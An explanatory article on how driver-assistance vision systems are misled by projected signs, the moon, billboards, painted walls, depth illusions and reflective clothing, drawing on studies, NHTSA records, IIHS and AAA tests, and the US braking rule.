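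The test images came from the same recordings as the training images, so the result is weak evidence of performance on new streets and surfaces. GhostBusters handles only signs, so it would not have prevented the braking for the projected pedestrian. A printed poster would pass two of its checks more easily than a projection, because a poster doesn't glow and has no bricks showing through.

When the researchers also attacked GhostBusters with eight white-box methods, it was on average more than 50% more accurate than its individual networks. The depth check is hard to defeat because an attacker who controls only a projector can change the pixels of the sign but not the wall behind it.

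Road authorities could help cars verify signs. Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019), in *MobilBye*, an earlier version of the Mobileye study, suggest printing a QR code on each sign with its type, location and a digital signature. A car could also compare detected signs with a database. Both methods would expose a stop sign in an advertisement as fake, but they depend on the car knowing where it is, so an attacker could undermine them by falsifying its satellite positioning. A database would also need regular updates, or the car might reject new signs.

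### The moon, a truck and a billboard

Tesla owners have recorded similar false detections without any attacker. In *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*, Levin collected several of their videos from 2020 and 2021. In one, a car repeatedly mistakes a low, yellow moon for an amber traffic light. The driver said the car slowed slightly but noticeably, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*.

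The moon can look like a traffic light in a single image. It is about half a degree wide, which is 9 pixels at a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and a 30-centimetre lamp is equally wide at 33 metres. A car approaching the lamp at 80 km/h would halve that distance in about 0.7 seconds, doubling the lamp's width in the image, while the moon would stay 9 pixels wide. Software could tell them apart by comparing the object's size over as little as one second.

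In June 2021 another video showed a Model 3 following a truck that was carrying traffic lights. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun Video Game* describes the car's display showing a stream of lights flying out of the truck at about 80 mph. The software probably treated each light as fixed to the ground, then detected it again further ahead after the car had passed that position. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* reports that the car did not appear to brake.

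Pictures of signs did affect the driving. One Tesla owner said his car always came to a full stop at the same place, where his video showed a stop sign printed on a billboard. Another Tesla began to slow for a Burger King sign on a 40 mph road, then continued. These accounts come from owners' videos rather than recorded data, but the repeated stops beside the same billboard are unlikely to be a coincidence. Levin notes that traffic light and stop sign control was still a test feature that drivers had to switch on.

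Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call such cases semantic anomalies, meaning unusual combinations of familiar objects. They argue that the detector may be right, since the truck really was carrying traffic lights, and that the mistake is to obey them. Common training datasets do not distinguish between working traffic lights and ones that a driver should ignore, so a detector that fits its training data perfectly could still cause the error.

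One driving-simulator study used 16 scenes with a stop sign on a billboard or poster and 18 with a traffic light on a truck. The simulated car used the object detector YOLOv8 and simple rules for obeying signs and lights. In every scene it stopped in an unsafe place, such as an intersection or a motorway. The planner had no rule for ignoring a sign, so the test shows what happens when a car does not check context. It does not measure how often a commercial car would stop.

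Their solution sends a text description of the scene to a language model twice per second and asks it what might confuse the car. They report that the model recognised such anomalies effectively and largely agreed with human judgement. But at two checks per second, a phantom sign shown for 125 ms would be visible during a check only about a quarter of the time.

Newer models that process images directly have made mistakes on the same kinds of scene. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes failures of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The model classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal because the sign offered a useful safety reminder. It classified one truck carrying a traffic light as abnormal only because the truck was out of line, and it did not mention the light on another truck. These are selected failures on simulated images,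 so they do not give an error rate, but they show that a transformer with access to the whole scene can still miss why a sign or light matters to a car.

### Unexplained braking in the Model 3 and Model Y

Far more Tesla owners have reported braking for which they could see no reason. NHTSA opened an inquiry into Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years on 16 February 2022, and closed it on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. The figures in this table come from the closing document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), where ODI stands for Office of Defects Investigation.

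| | |
|---|---|
| Cars covered | 695,000 |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 |
| Reports from Tesla | 25,731 |
| Total without duplicates | 25,900 |
| Crashes, injuries and deaths | 0 |
| Incidents reported in 2024 | 45 |
| Incidents reported in 2025 | 19 |
| Incidents reported in 2026 before closure | 3 |

Drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. They usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. It happened only when cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on, and NHTSA distinguishes it from automatic emergency braking.

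Losing 10 mph in three seconds is mild braking, about 1.5 metres per second squared. Losing 20 mph in one second would be about 9 metres per second squared, close to the limit of tyre grip. If a following driver did not react while the car ahead braked, the gap would shrink by 2 to 13 metres. A two-second gap at 65 mph is 58 metres, which supports NHTSA's view that the hazard was low for drivers who kept a normal distance. A driver following at 15 metres would have had very little room.

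Complaint counts are an unreliable measure of how often the braking happened. NHTSA counted 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by the day it opened the inquiry, though its opening document, *ODI Resume* (2022), gives 354. Complaints rose around the time of a recall, the opening of the inquiry and related news reports, which may have prompted owners to report earlier incidents. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the braking. Reports later fell sharply, but this could be partly because publicity faded.

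NHTSA did not identify a cause, and its closing document does not mention billboards, projections or other pictures. Many complaints described sunny weather with shadows on the road, which makes projections unlikely because sunlight would wash them out. Shadows are a more plausible cause. The depth network MonoDepth used a dark lower edge as a sign of an obstacle, and a Tesla network might have learned something similar. But shadows are common on sunny roads, so drivers would often mention them even if they had nothing to do with the braking. Testing this would require comparing how often cars braked on similar roads with and without shadows.

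NHTSA also found that some patterns in Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Removing radar could have increased false braking if the earlier software had used it to reject false detections by the camera. However, the Model X in the phantom experiments braked for a projected person even though it had radar. NHTSA stated that closing the inquiry did not rule out a safety defect, and it can take further action if new evidence appears.

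## A wall painted as a road, and other flat pictures that look deep

A projected figure makes a car brake for something that is not there. A picture of an open road, placed across a real road, can also hide an obstacle. In March 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, built a wall with such a picture on it and drove a Tesla Model Y toward the wall.

### Rober's wall

Rober took the idea from the Road Runner cartoons, in which a coyote paints a tunnel on a rock face. His crew put up a freestanding foam wall painted to look like the road, sky and landscape around it. The Model Y was on Autopilot and hit the wall at 40 mph, according to 98.7 The River's *SELF-DRIVING TESLA CRASHES INTO WALL PAINTED TO LOOK LIKE A ROAD* (2025). A Lexus test vehicle equipped by the lidar maker Luminar stopped in front of it. George (2025), in *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)*,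 quotes Rober's conclusion that the Tesla would go through such a wall "without even a slight tap on the brakes".

Earlier in the video, both cars stopped for a simulated child that suddenly appeared in front of them. The Tesla could therefore detect and brake for an ordinary-looking obstacle, so the picture is the most likely reason for the crash.

The picture made no difference to the lidar. Radar might have done worse, because this kind of foam reflects radio waves very weakly.

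### What the critics disputed

Rober called his video "Can You Fool a Self Driving Car?" but used Autopilot instead of the more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD). Critics also doubted that Autopilot was on. EarlyGame reports that some viewers did not see the blue lane markings that the car's display normally shows when Autopilot is on.

Rober responded by posting what he called the raw footage, but Autopilot came on at 42 mph in that footage and at 39 mph in the original video. A user quoted in Tesla North's *Busted* (2025) said the car was also much closer to the wall when Autopilot came on in the raw footage. The two clips probably show different runs. An article on TechYes treats multiple takes as normal for a YouTube video, which is fair, but they weaken the test as evidence because viewers cannot tell how many runs there were or whether the car stopped in any of them.

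The raw footage also shows Autopilot switching off just before the impact. Kevin Paffrath, another YouTuber, argued that Rober had disengaged it himself. According to Tangermann's *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall*, Rober replied that he did not know why it disengaged 17 frames before the wall, but that his feet were not touching the brake or accelerator. He did not mention the steering wheel, which can also disengage Autopilot.

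Whatever the cause, Autopilot switched off too late for the disengagement to explain why the car had not braked. At common video speeds of 24 to 60 frames per second, the 17 frames between disengagement and impact last 0.3 to 0.7 seconds, in which a car at 40 mph covers 5 to 13 metres. Hard braking from that speed takes about 23 metres, so the car was already too close to stop. According to ZME Science, Autopilot also gave up control less than one second before the first impact in 16 earlier crashes.

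Neither Autopilot nor automatic emergency braking stopped the car. Switching Autopilot on late is a better objection, since it leaves the system less time to react, but emergency braking normally works without Autopilot.

The last dispute concerned Luminar, whose products compete with Tesla's camera-only approach. Luminar supplied the Lexus, its logo is prominent in the video, and it showed the video on its website before removing it. Paffrath alleged that Luminar was paying Rober, but this remains unproven. Even without payment, the company had an interest in the result, so repeating the test without its involvement was more useful than arguing further about the footage.

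### The same trick on two other Teslas

Kyle Paul, a YouTuber with a much smaller audience, published a repeat of the test later that month. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) describes his wall, printed to look like a continuation of the road. He drove on a closed course with FSD on in every run. The details in the table come from Dnistran's *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* (2025) and Tangermann's *Someone Else Tested Whether a Tesla Will Really Crash Into a Wall*.

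| | 2022 Model Y | 2025 Cybertruck |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla hardware generation | HW3 | HW4 |
| FSD version | 12.5.4.2 | 13.2.8 |
| Wall on the car's display | Only when almost touching it | From an early stage |
| Result in every run | Paul had to brake | Car stopped by itself |

Paul had propped his wall against a truck, so he could not let the Model Y drive through it, and the runs do not rule out that the car would have tried to brake very late. But after stopping, he crept towards the wall, and the display still did not show it. He said the car first began to register its own shadow on the wall, then the wall itself once the car was nearly touching it.

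The result with his Model Y largely answers the objection that Rober should have used FSD, at least for the older hardware. FSD version 12.6 was already available for that car, though Dnistran doubts it would have changed the result.

The Cybertruck's success is harder to explain. Its cameras pick up more detail than the Model Y's, and its software can process their video at full resolution. Either could help it detect a seam, a shadow or the grain of the print. The vehicles also differ in height, which changes how well the picture lines up with the road behind it.

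On a straight, flat road, lane lines painted on a wall join up with the real ones at any distance, as long as the point where the painted lines converge is exactly at the height of the camera. Suppose the picture suited the Model Y and the Cybertruck's camera was 20 centimetres higher. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the painted lines would then converge

1,000 × 0.2 / 50 = 4 pixels

below the true horizon at 50 metres, and 8 pixels below it at 25 metres. The lane lines would also bend where the wall meets the road. Paul's test cannot separate this effect from the better cameras or the newer software. Running both vehicles at pictures made for their own camera heights would remove it.

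Tesla has since released version 14.3 for HW4 cars, according to S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*, so the Cybertruck's result applies to an old version. The Model Y's result may stay relevant longer, because hundreds of thousands of cars may still have the older HW3 computer, by Tangermann's estimate.

### How movement gives the wall away

A perfect picture of a road looks exactly like the road in a single image, but the two behave differently when the car moves. Take a point at a distance Z ahead of the camera that appears x pixels from the centre of the image. As the car approaches at speed v, the point moves outwards at a rate of xv / Z pixels per second. Dividing its position by this rate gives

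x / (xv / Z) = Z / v

which is the time to contact, meaning the time until the camera draws level with the point.

Every point on a wall that stands squarely across the road has the same Z, so every point has the same time to contact. If the wall is 50 metres away and the car is travelling at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), that time is 2.8 seconds. The picture expands evenly as the car approaches, like a photograph being enlarged. On a real road, nearer points have shorter times to contact than distant ones, so the image expands unevenly.

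The table shows how far several points move in the image during one second, with a camera 1.4 metres above the road. The painted version is on a wall that starts 50 metres away.

| What the point shows | Time to contact if real | Movement if real | Movement if painted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road 50 m ahead | 2.8 s | 15.6 pixels | 15.6 pixels |
| Road 100 m ahead | 5.6 s | 3.0 pixels | 7.8 pixels |
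| Road 200 m ahead | 11.2 s | 0.7 pixels | 3.9 pixels |
| Tree 200 m ahead, 10 m to the side | 11.2 s | 4.9 pixels | 27.8 pixels |

The foot of the wall doesn't help in detecting it, because it really is 50 metres away and moves in the image as the road there would. The painted tree is the clearest sign of the wall, since it moves almost six times as far as a real tree would. The car needs about 23 metres to stop, so it has 1.5 seconds after passing the 50-metre mark to detect the difference. That would be ample time for a camera that takes dozens of images per second.

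A network that receives one image at a time cannot use this cue. It gets the position x of each point but not how fast the point moves, and the two scenes in the table start with identical positions. No design or training data can enable the network to tell them apart unless the picture has a visible flaw, such as an edge, a shadow falling across the sky or light from the wrong direction.

A network that receives several images has the information to tell a painted road from a real one, but may not use it. In ordinary driving recordings, things that look far away also move like distant things, so a network can learn to judge distance correctly from appearance alone. Tesla's system works with video, and the Model Y in Paul's test still failed.

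It is also uncertain whether the Cybertruck used its own movement to detect the wall. Parking one at different distances from the wall would help to find out. If the display showed the wall while the vehicle was parked, the software must have found a flaw in the picture or compared images from several cameras.

### Illusions measured with lidar

Two YouTube videos cannot show how common the weakness is. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of depth networks on flat pictures that look three-dimensional. Its dataset contains almost 3,000 scenes with five types of illusion: paintings on walls and floors, printed or drawn pictures, videos playing on screens, holograms and mirrors.

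Most of the 178,912 training images come from internet videos, which have no measured distances. The researchers estimated depth with Depth Anything V2, a widely used transformer model, but its estimates inside the illusions were completely wrong. So they marked each illusion by hand and replaced the estimates there with a flat plane fitted to the surrounding surface.

The researchers measured real depths for the test images by filming 72 scenes with a two-lens camera and a lidar depth camera fixed side by side. This gave 617 usable images, which cover only paintings, pictures and replayed videos.

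The main score is based on disparity, the shift of a point between the left and right images. A pixel counts as wrong if its disparity is off by more than 2 pixels. The same disparity error causes a larger distance error for points farther away. With the 30-centimetre camera spacing used earlier, a point 5 metres away has a disparity of 60 pixels, and a 2-pixel error changes its estimated distance by about 17 centimetres. At 50 metres the disparity is 6 pixels, and the same error changes the estimate to 37.5 or 75 metres.

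| Model | Input | Wrong by more than 2 pixels | Wrong by more than 5 pixels | Within about 25% of the true distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One image | 61% | 31% | 93% |
| Depth Pro, overall scale corrected | One image | 45% | 25% | 94% |
| DUSt3R | Several views | 53% | 37% | 87% |
| VGGT | Several views | 53% | 37% | 78% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Image pair | 24% | 3% | 99% |
| Yao and colleagues' model | Image pair | 27% | 4% | 100% |

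RAFT-Stereo, a stereo matching network built from convolutional layers, did much better than the single-image transformers. Painted detail makes an illusion easy to match between two images. Disparity depends on distance, whatever the picture shows, so a tree painted on a wall 50 metres away has the same disparity as the wall, 6 pixels, while a real tree at 200 metres would have 1.5.

The results for VGGT and DUSt3R are more worrying for cars. Both are transformers that combine several views of a scene, so they could have detected that the pictures were flat. Yao and colleagues attribute the models' errors to a strong bias towards single-image cues. This supports the suspicion that a driving network given several images won't necessarily check appearance against movement.

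The comparison may be unfair, because Yao and colleagues write that they fine-tuned "the models" on their illusion images before the test but do not list which ones. *The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025), which reprints the scores, marks only Yao and colleagues' own model as fine-tuned. If that is correct, RAFT-Stereo had no training on the illusions, and comparing it with Depth Anything V2 is fair. If Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned the stereo networks, some of those networks' advantage comes from that training.

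As the last column of the table shows, Depth Anything V2 was within about 25% of the true distance for 93% of pixels, so the false depth it gave flat pictures usually didn't place them far from their real position. However, Nguyen and colleagues describe the test scenes as small tabletop and indoor wall scenes, where a picture is seldom much farther away than its surroundings. Rober's wall showed a road that continued far beyond it, so a network that treated the painted road as real could have been wrong by much more than 25%.

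### Mirrors and glass

Two cameras can help show that a painting is flat because the colours they match between their images lie on its surface. They fail on a mirror or a window because the details they match belong to reflections or to objects behind the glass.

Suppose a car is 20 metres from a building with a mirrored front, and a tree stands 10 metres in front of the building, off to one side. The tree's reflection appears 10 metres behind the glass, 30 metres from the car. Stereo matching finds the reflected branches in both images and correctly calculates their distance as 30 metres, but the glass is only 20 metres away. Estimates based on movement have the same error. At 40 mph they give a time to contact of 1.7 seconds, while the car would reach the building in 1.1. A lidar pulse can also bounce off the mirror to the tree and back, which makes lidar measure the longer path.

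Clear glass causes a similar error, because the cameras match whatever lies behind it. Yao and colleagues measured this on Booster, an existing dataset with many shiny and transparent objects. The table gives the share of pixels whose disparity is off by more than 2 pixels.

| Model | Transparent surfaces | Other surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 78% | 47% |
| VGGT | 72% | 32% |
| RAFT-Stereo | 68% | 13% |
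| Yao and colleagues' model | 57% | 10% |

RAFT-Stereo was wrong about five times as often on transparent surfaces as elsewhere, and lost most of its advantage over the single-image model. Adding a second camera therefore solves the problem of painted walls, but not of glass walls.

Yao and colleagues' own model estimates depth both by stereo matching and from a single image with Depth Anything V2. A vision-language model then receives the photograph and both estimates, along with a question about mirrors, windows and other transparent or reflective objects. Its internal features help produce a map of how much to trust the stereo estimate at each point. Where that trust is low, the system can rely more on the single-image estimate, which it first rescales to match the stereo estimate in the trusted areas.

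On transparent surfaces in Booster, combining the two estimates without the vision-language model got 68% to 70% of pixels wrong, and adding the model reduced this to 57%. This suggests that recognising windows helps, though most of those pixels were still wrong. On painted and printed illusions, the system did slightly worse than RAFT-Stereo alone. Nguyen and colleagues also note that the vision-language model adds a lot of computation, which a car would have to repeat many times per second.

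### Street art that becomes relief

Rober's wall hid an obstacle, but pavement art can have the opposite effect, making flat ground look like a hole or a block. Nguyen and colleagues collected 468 photographs of chalk drawings, murals and large advertisements that create this impression. About 80% show outdoor scenes, 40% show pictures on pedestrian walkways, and 8% resemble billboards. They outlined each illusion by hand, leaving out any real people or objects standing on it.

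They also took four crops from each photograph, in which the illusion filled at least 40% of the image and much of the surrounding scene was missing. In one driving scene, Depth Anything V2 correctly predicted a flat road from the whole photograph, but predicted large obstacles that did not exist when given only the part with the painting. The kerbs, buildings and horizon had apparently helped it to interpret the road. A car might lose some of that context when a lorry blocks the view, though it would still have a wider image than most of these crops, as well as earlier images if its software keeps them.

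The photographs come without measured distances, so Nguyen and colleagues devised two scores that do not need them. Both measure how sharply the predicted surface bends. For three neighbouring pixels with predicted values of 10, 11 and 12, the slope is constant, and

10 − 2 × 11 + 12 = 0

If the third value is 14, the result is 2, which indicates a bend. The deviation score adds up the strongest 10% of bends inside the illusion, for both the full photograph and the crop, and combines these sums across all photographs. A high score means the network predicted relief on a flat surface. The confusion score compares the average bending in the full photograph with that in the crop, and rises when removing the context changes the prediction.

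To test whether the deviation score responds to illusions rather than to cropping or camera noise, the researchers used an image editor to replace the art in four scenes with ordinary ground. The edited scenes scored 53.5 and the originals 861. Adding noise to the edited scenes raised their score to 65 at most. The gap is large, but the test covered only four scenes, and the edited ground may have been plainer than the art. Replacing the art with an equally busy pattern that does not look three-dimensional would show more clearly whether the illusion caused the difference.

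All the depth models scored well above that control. Depth Pro scored 649, the large version of Depth Anything V2 scored 995, and Marigold, which adapts an image generator to predict depth, scored 1,427. The original Depth Anything scored between 460 and 495, roughly half as much as the corresponding V2 versions. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to V2's sharper output, which gives crisper edges to a block that isn't there.

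Versions of Depth Anything V2 specialised for outdoor scenes scored higher than the indoor versions, at 1,439 against 707 for the medium size. The researchers think that training on indoor images, with their clutter and varied textures, makes a network more sensitive to local detail. The medium outdoor version often rendered a painting on the ground as an upright obstacle. When it ignored an illusion, it often relied on cues at the sides, such as kerbs and the horizon. Driving software trained mostly on roads could have a similar weakness, but nobody has run this benchmark on a carmaker's network.

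A network can score low and still estimate the scene's depth incorrectly. The largest outdoor version scored lower than the medium one partly because it replaced some illusions with smooth patches that matched neither the painting nor the ground. The score would also miss the failure in Rober's test. Many depth networks output inverse depth, which is high for near things and low for distant ones. In inverse depth, a flat road is a perfectly even slope. A network that mistook the painted wall for a flat road would output that slope, with almost no bends until the painted horizon, and could score close to zero even though the car would hit the wall.

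### Training a network to flatten pictures

Nguyen and colleagues also used their photographs to retrain Depth Anything V2. They kept one copy of the network fixed and added a small set of about 4 million trainable weights to another. Inside each illusion, training penalised bends in the predicted surface and pulled it towards simple surfaces fitted to a thin ring of real ground or wall around the picture. Everywhere else, training kept the trainable copy's predictions close to those of the fixed one, so that it would not flatten real objects too.

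On 47 photographs held back from training, the deviation score fell 94%, from 995 to 59, and the confusion score fell 87%. These figures overstate the method's success, because training penalised the same kind of bend that the scores measure. A cruder version, which retrained the whole image encoder, cut the deviation score to 28, but the network could no longer judge depth reliably in ordinary photographs. It picked the nearer of two points only 58.5% of the time, little better than guessing, compared with 96.1% for the main method.

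The test on Yao and colleagues' images is more convincing, since those images have measured distances and were not used in the retraining. The share of pixels wrong by more than 2 pixels fell from 61% to 27%, close to RAFT-Stereo's 24%, even though the retrained network takes only one image as input. The share wrong by more than 5 pixels fell from 31% to 7%, still about twice RAFT-Stereo's.

A single image still cannot show that a perfect picture is flat, but most pictures are imperfect or have visible surroundings, such as the edge of a sheet of paper or the paving around a chalk drawing. A network can learn that these signs usually mean a flat surface, but it has fewer of them to use when a realistic picture fills the view. The failures that Nguyen and colleagues report include a photorealistic scene at long distance, which is close to what Rober painted, and a drawing of a cube that seems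 to stick out of the ground.

The flattening step hardly changed accuracy on ordinary images, including KITTI driving images, where the mean relative error was 34.2% with the step and 34.1% without it. But the researchers have not yet tested the network on potholes, kerbs or speed bumps. A real pothole and a good drawing of one can look alike in a single image, so a network that has learned to flatten the drawing might also flatten the real pothole.

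## Reflective clothing that hides pedestrians from automatic braking

When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested three cars at night, two of them did not slow at all for a pedestrian dummy with reflective strips on its limbs. Reflective clothing is meant to make people easier to see, unlike Mark Rober's wall, which he built to fool a camera, or patterns computed to defeat a detector.

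### Four outfits and three light levels

For *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all 2023 models, at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore one of four outfits: all black, black with a reflective running jacket, black with 3-centimetre reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or all white. The crosswalk lighting was set to 0, 10 or 20 lux. US authorities recommend 20 lux.

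The dummy crossed from either side, which made 24 combinations with low beams. Two more used high beams, black clothing and no street lighting. Each car had up to three runs per combination, but the researchers skipped the remaining runs if, for example, the car barely slowed or almost stopped twice in a row.

| Car | Runs | Runs that hit the dummy | Average slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 55 | 84% | 22% |
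| Mazda CX-5 | 59 | 88% | 41% |
| Subaru Forester | 53 | 2% | 98% |

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) breaks the slowing down by outfit and light. These are the figures for the Honda and the Mazda with low beams:

| Car and street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
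| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

With high beams and black clothing, the Honda slowed by 40% and the Mazda by 68%.

The strips are the clearest problem, since neither car slowed for them at any light level. The Honda never slowed for the jacket either, but the Mazda slowed more for it than for black clothing, except at 20 lux. Without street lighting, the Honda on low beams did not react to any outfit, so the evidence that reflective clothing made it perform worse comes from the lit crosswalks.

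Each figure in the second table comes from only about four runs, because the cars averaged roughly two runs per combination and the table pools both crossing directions. Kidd and Spivey did no statistical tests, and the Honda's drop from 95% to 62% for white clothing as the light increased could easily be due to chance. The zeros for the strips are more reliable, because they held for two cars at three light levels and in both directions.

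The Subaru stopped in time in every run but one, in which the dummy wore the strips at 10 lux. IIHS states that the car slowed by more than 80% even then, but the paper's averages point to a much worse failure. If 52 runs ended in a full stop and one in 82% slowing, the average would be

(52 × 100 + 82) / 53 = 99.7%

The paper's figure of 98% is possible only if the car slowed by at most about 20% in the failed run. The 82% is probably the average of all runs with that outfit and light level. So the best of the three cars also had its only failure with the strips, and it hit the dummy at close to full speed.

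### How strips could break up a person

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have treated the strips on black clothing as "a segmented form rather than a complete human form". Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, and a car's camera sits close enough to the headlights to receive much of it. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.8-metre adult 20 metres away appears 90 pixels tall, and a 3-centimetre strip appears 1.5 pixels wide. The camera would record a few thin, very bright lines with dark gaps between them.

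An edge filter like the one described for the Williston trailer shows why this could matter. If a black sleeve has a brightness of 12 and the night behind it 8, the filter gives 3 × (12 − 8) = 12 at the edge of the arm. Where the sleeve meets a strip with a brightness of 255, it gives 3 × (255 − 12) = 729. The response is therefore about 60 times stronger along the strips than along the outline of the body. A detector that learned people as connected shapes with a head, trunk and legs may find too little of that shape to give a high confidence score.

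Reflective strips on the joints have the opposite effect on human drivers, helping them recognise a pedestrian because the brain readily interprets the strips' movement as walking. As with the painted wall, a detector needs several images to use movement, and it must have learned to connect moving strips with a person.

This explanation is a hypothesis, because the carmakers' networks are closed and Kidd and Spivey measured only how the cars moved, not what their software detected. The camera may instead have lowered its exposure in response to the bright strips, leaving the black clothing too dark to detect. Unlike glare across the whole image, this would affect only part of it. A broken outline also doesn't explain all the results. The jacket worn with black trousers splits the body into bright and dark parts too, yet it helped the Mazda when there was no street lighting. Recording the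 networks' detections during such a test would show whether they missed the dummy or detected it and rejected it later.

The choice of test dummy may have contributed. Dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers. In the night ratings IIHS used before 2024, the Forester earned the top grade, "superior", and the CR-V earned "advanced". Kidd and Spivey warn that fixed specifications for dummies may encourage carmakers to design software narrowly around those specifications.

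### Two cameras against camera and radar

All three cars had at least one forward camera, and two also had radar. Kidd and Spivey do not name those two, but they were almost certainly the Honda and the Mazda, because Subaru's system of that generation, EyeSight, relies on a pair of cameras to detect pedestrians. Both the Honda and the Mazda did far worse than the Subaru.

Clothing has little effect on a radar echo, so the radars probably received much the same signal from every outfit. They still did not trigger braking for the outfit with strips. As in the trailer crashes, the likely reason is that the software required the camera to confirm what the object was, though neither maker has published its rule.

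A pair of cameras could help because stereo matching measures distance without having to recognise a person. With cameras 30 centimetres apart, a reflective strip 20 metres away shifts by 15 pixels between the two images, and its sharp edges are easy to match. The Subaru could have detected something solid in its path even if its network did not recognise a human outline.

But the cars also differed in headlights, camera sensitivity, training data and braking rules. The Subaru also stopped for black clothing in the dark, while the Honda did nothing, so the Subaru's advantage was not specific to reflective material. The Subaru's results show that a camera-based car on sale in 2023 could handle nearly all of these conditions. Testing whether the second camera made the difference would require repeating the runs in the same car with that camera switched off.

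### A repeat with real work clothing

The IIHS strips were on black fabric, while road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow, which might keep the body visible as one shape. The American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) tested high-visibility clothing on a dummy. The dummy wore a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material that met Class 3 of the American standard for such clothing. It crossed at walking pace in front of cars travelling at 25 mph, and each car had five runs per condition. The night runs used low beams and no street lighting.

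At night, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the Toyota Camry avoided it in all five runs, the Tesla Model 3 in four, the Honda Accord in two and the Chevrolet Malibu in one. Together, the cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs, or 60%. In AAA's 2019 test, earlier versions of the same four models hit the dummy every time without warning or braking.

In one collision, the Accord began to brake 5.9 metres from the dummy, too late to stop, and hit it at 17.5 km/h. Stopping from 40 km/h takes 6.3 metres even at 1 g, about the hardest braking in the test. The drivers also lifted off the accelerator within half a second of a warning, which made a collision easier to avoid than if they had not reacted.

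When the dummy wore high-visibility clothing at night, the Camry again avoided every collision. The Accord hit the dummy all five times without warning or braking. By day, it had stopped for the same clothing in every run, about as early as for ordinary clothing. The Accord could evidently detect a person dressed this way, and it failed only when its headlights were the main source of light. This fits the explanation based on reflected light and suggests that fluorescent fabric does not solve the problem for Honda's system.

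Five runs is a small sample, however. The Accord had responded to the dummy in ordinary clothing in three of five night runs. If clothing made no difference, the chance that all three responses in the ten runs would fall in the ordinary-clothing group is 1 in 12. The result is more convincing because another Honda, the CR-V that IIHS tested, never slowed for the reflective jacket or strips.

AAA found that the clothing improved avoidance at night in some cases. The Camry's record was already perfect, so the improvement must have come from the Malibu, the Model 3 or both. The Camry, like the Accord, combines a camera with radar, so this combination does not by itself cause the failure.

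### Who is exposed and how the makers responded

People who work on the road in such clothing are most at risk. They include road crews, police, firefighters, ambulance staff and breakdown mechanics. Runners and cyclists wear similar material. Greg Brannon, who directs AAA's automotive engineering research, specifically mentioned roadside assistance workers when he called for further refinement (Carrier Management, 2025).

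AAA cites an estimate of 7,318 pedestrians killed on American roads in 2023, about 77% of them (roughly 5,600) at night. Neither AAA nor IIHS reports how many wore reflective clothing, so their tests can't be used to estimate how many deaths the fault causes. Earlier IIHS research found that pedestrian braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, where the clothing problem adds to this more general weakness.

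IIHS reports that carmakers were already working on night performance because its newer ratings emphasise it. Its release includes no response from Honda or Mazda to the clothing results. IIHS president David Harkey called it "untenable" that clothes worn for safety may make people harder for the technology to recognise, and said some carmakers need to adjust their systems.

### What the US braking rule would catch

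The United States has adopted a rule requiring automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks, including braking for pedestrians in the dark. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), specifies three nighttime test scenarios. The road must be almost completely dark, at 0.2 lux or less, and testers run each scenario with low beams and again with high beams.

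| Adult dummy at night | Speed of the car | Speed of the dummy |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | 0 |
| Walking in the same direction as the car | 10–65 km/h | 5 km/h |

Under the rule, a car that slows down but still touches the dummy fails. Judging by IIHS's tests with a dummy in black clothing, the 2023 CR-V and CX-5 would fail with either low or high beams. The rule should therefore force carmakers to fix much of automatic braking's general weakness at night.

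The rule's tests would probably not reveal the fault with reflective clothing, because none of them requires a reflective jacket, reflective strips or any other change to the dummy's clothes. The dummy follows a fixed specification based on a 2018 international standard, according to NIST, the US standards institute. A maker could therefore pass every test with software that ignores a road worker in reflective clothing. The rule also leaves out lit crosswalks, where the CR-V slowed for ordinary clothing but not for reflective clothing. Kidd and Spivey recommend varying the dummy's clothes, which would be a small change to the existing tests.

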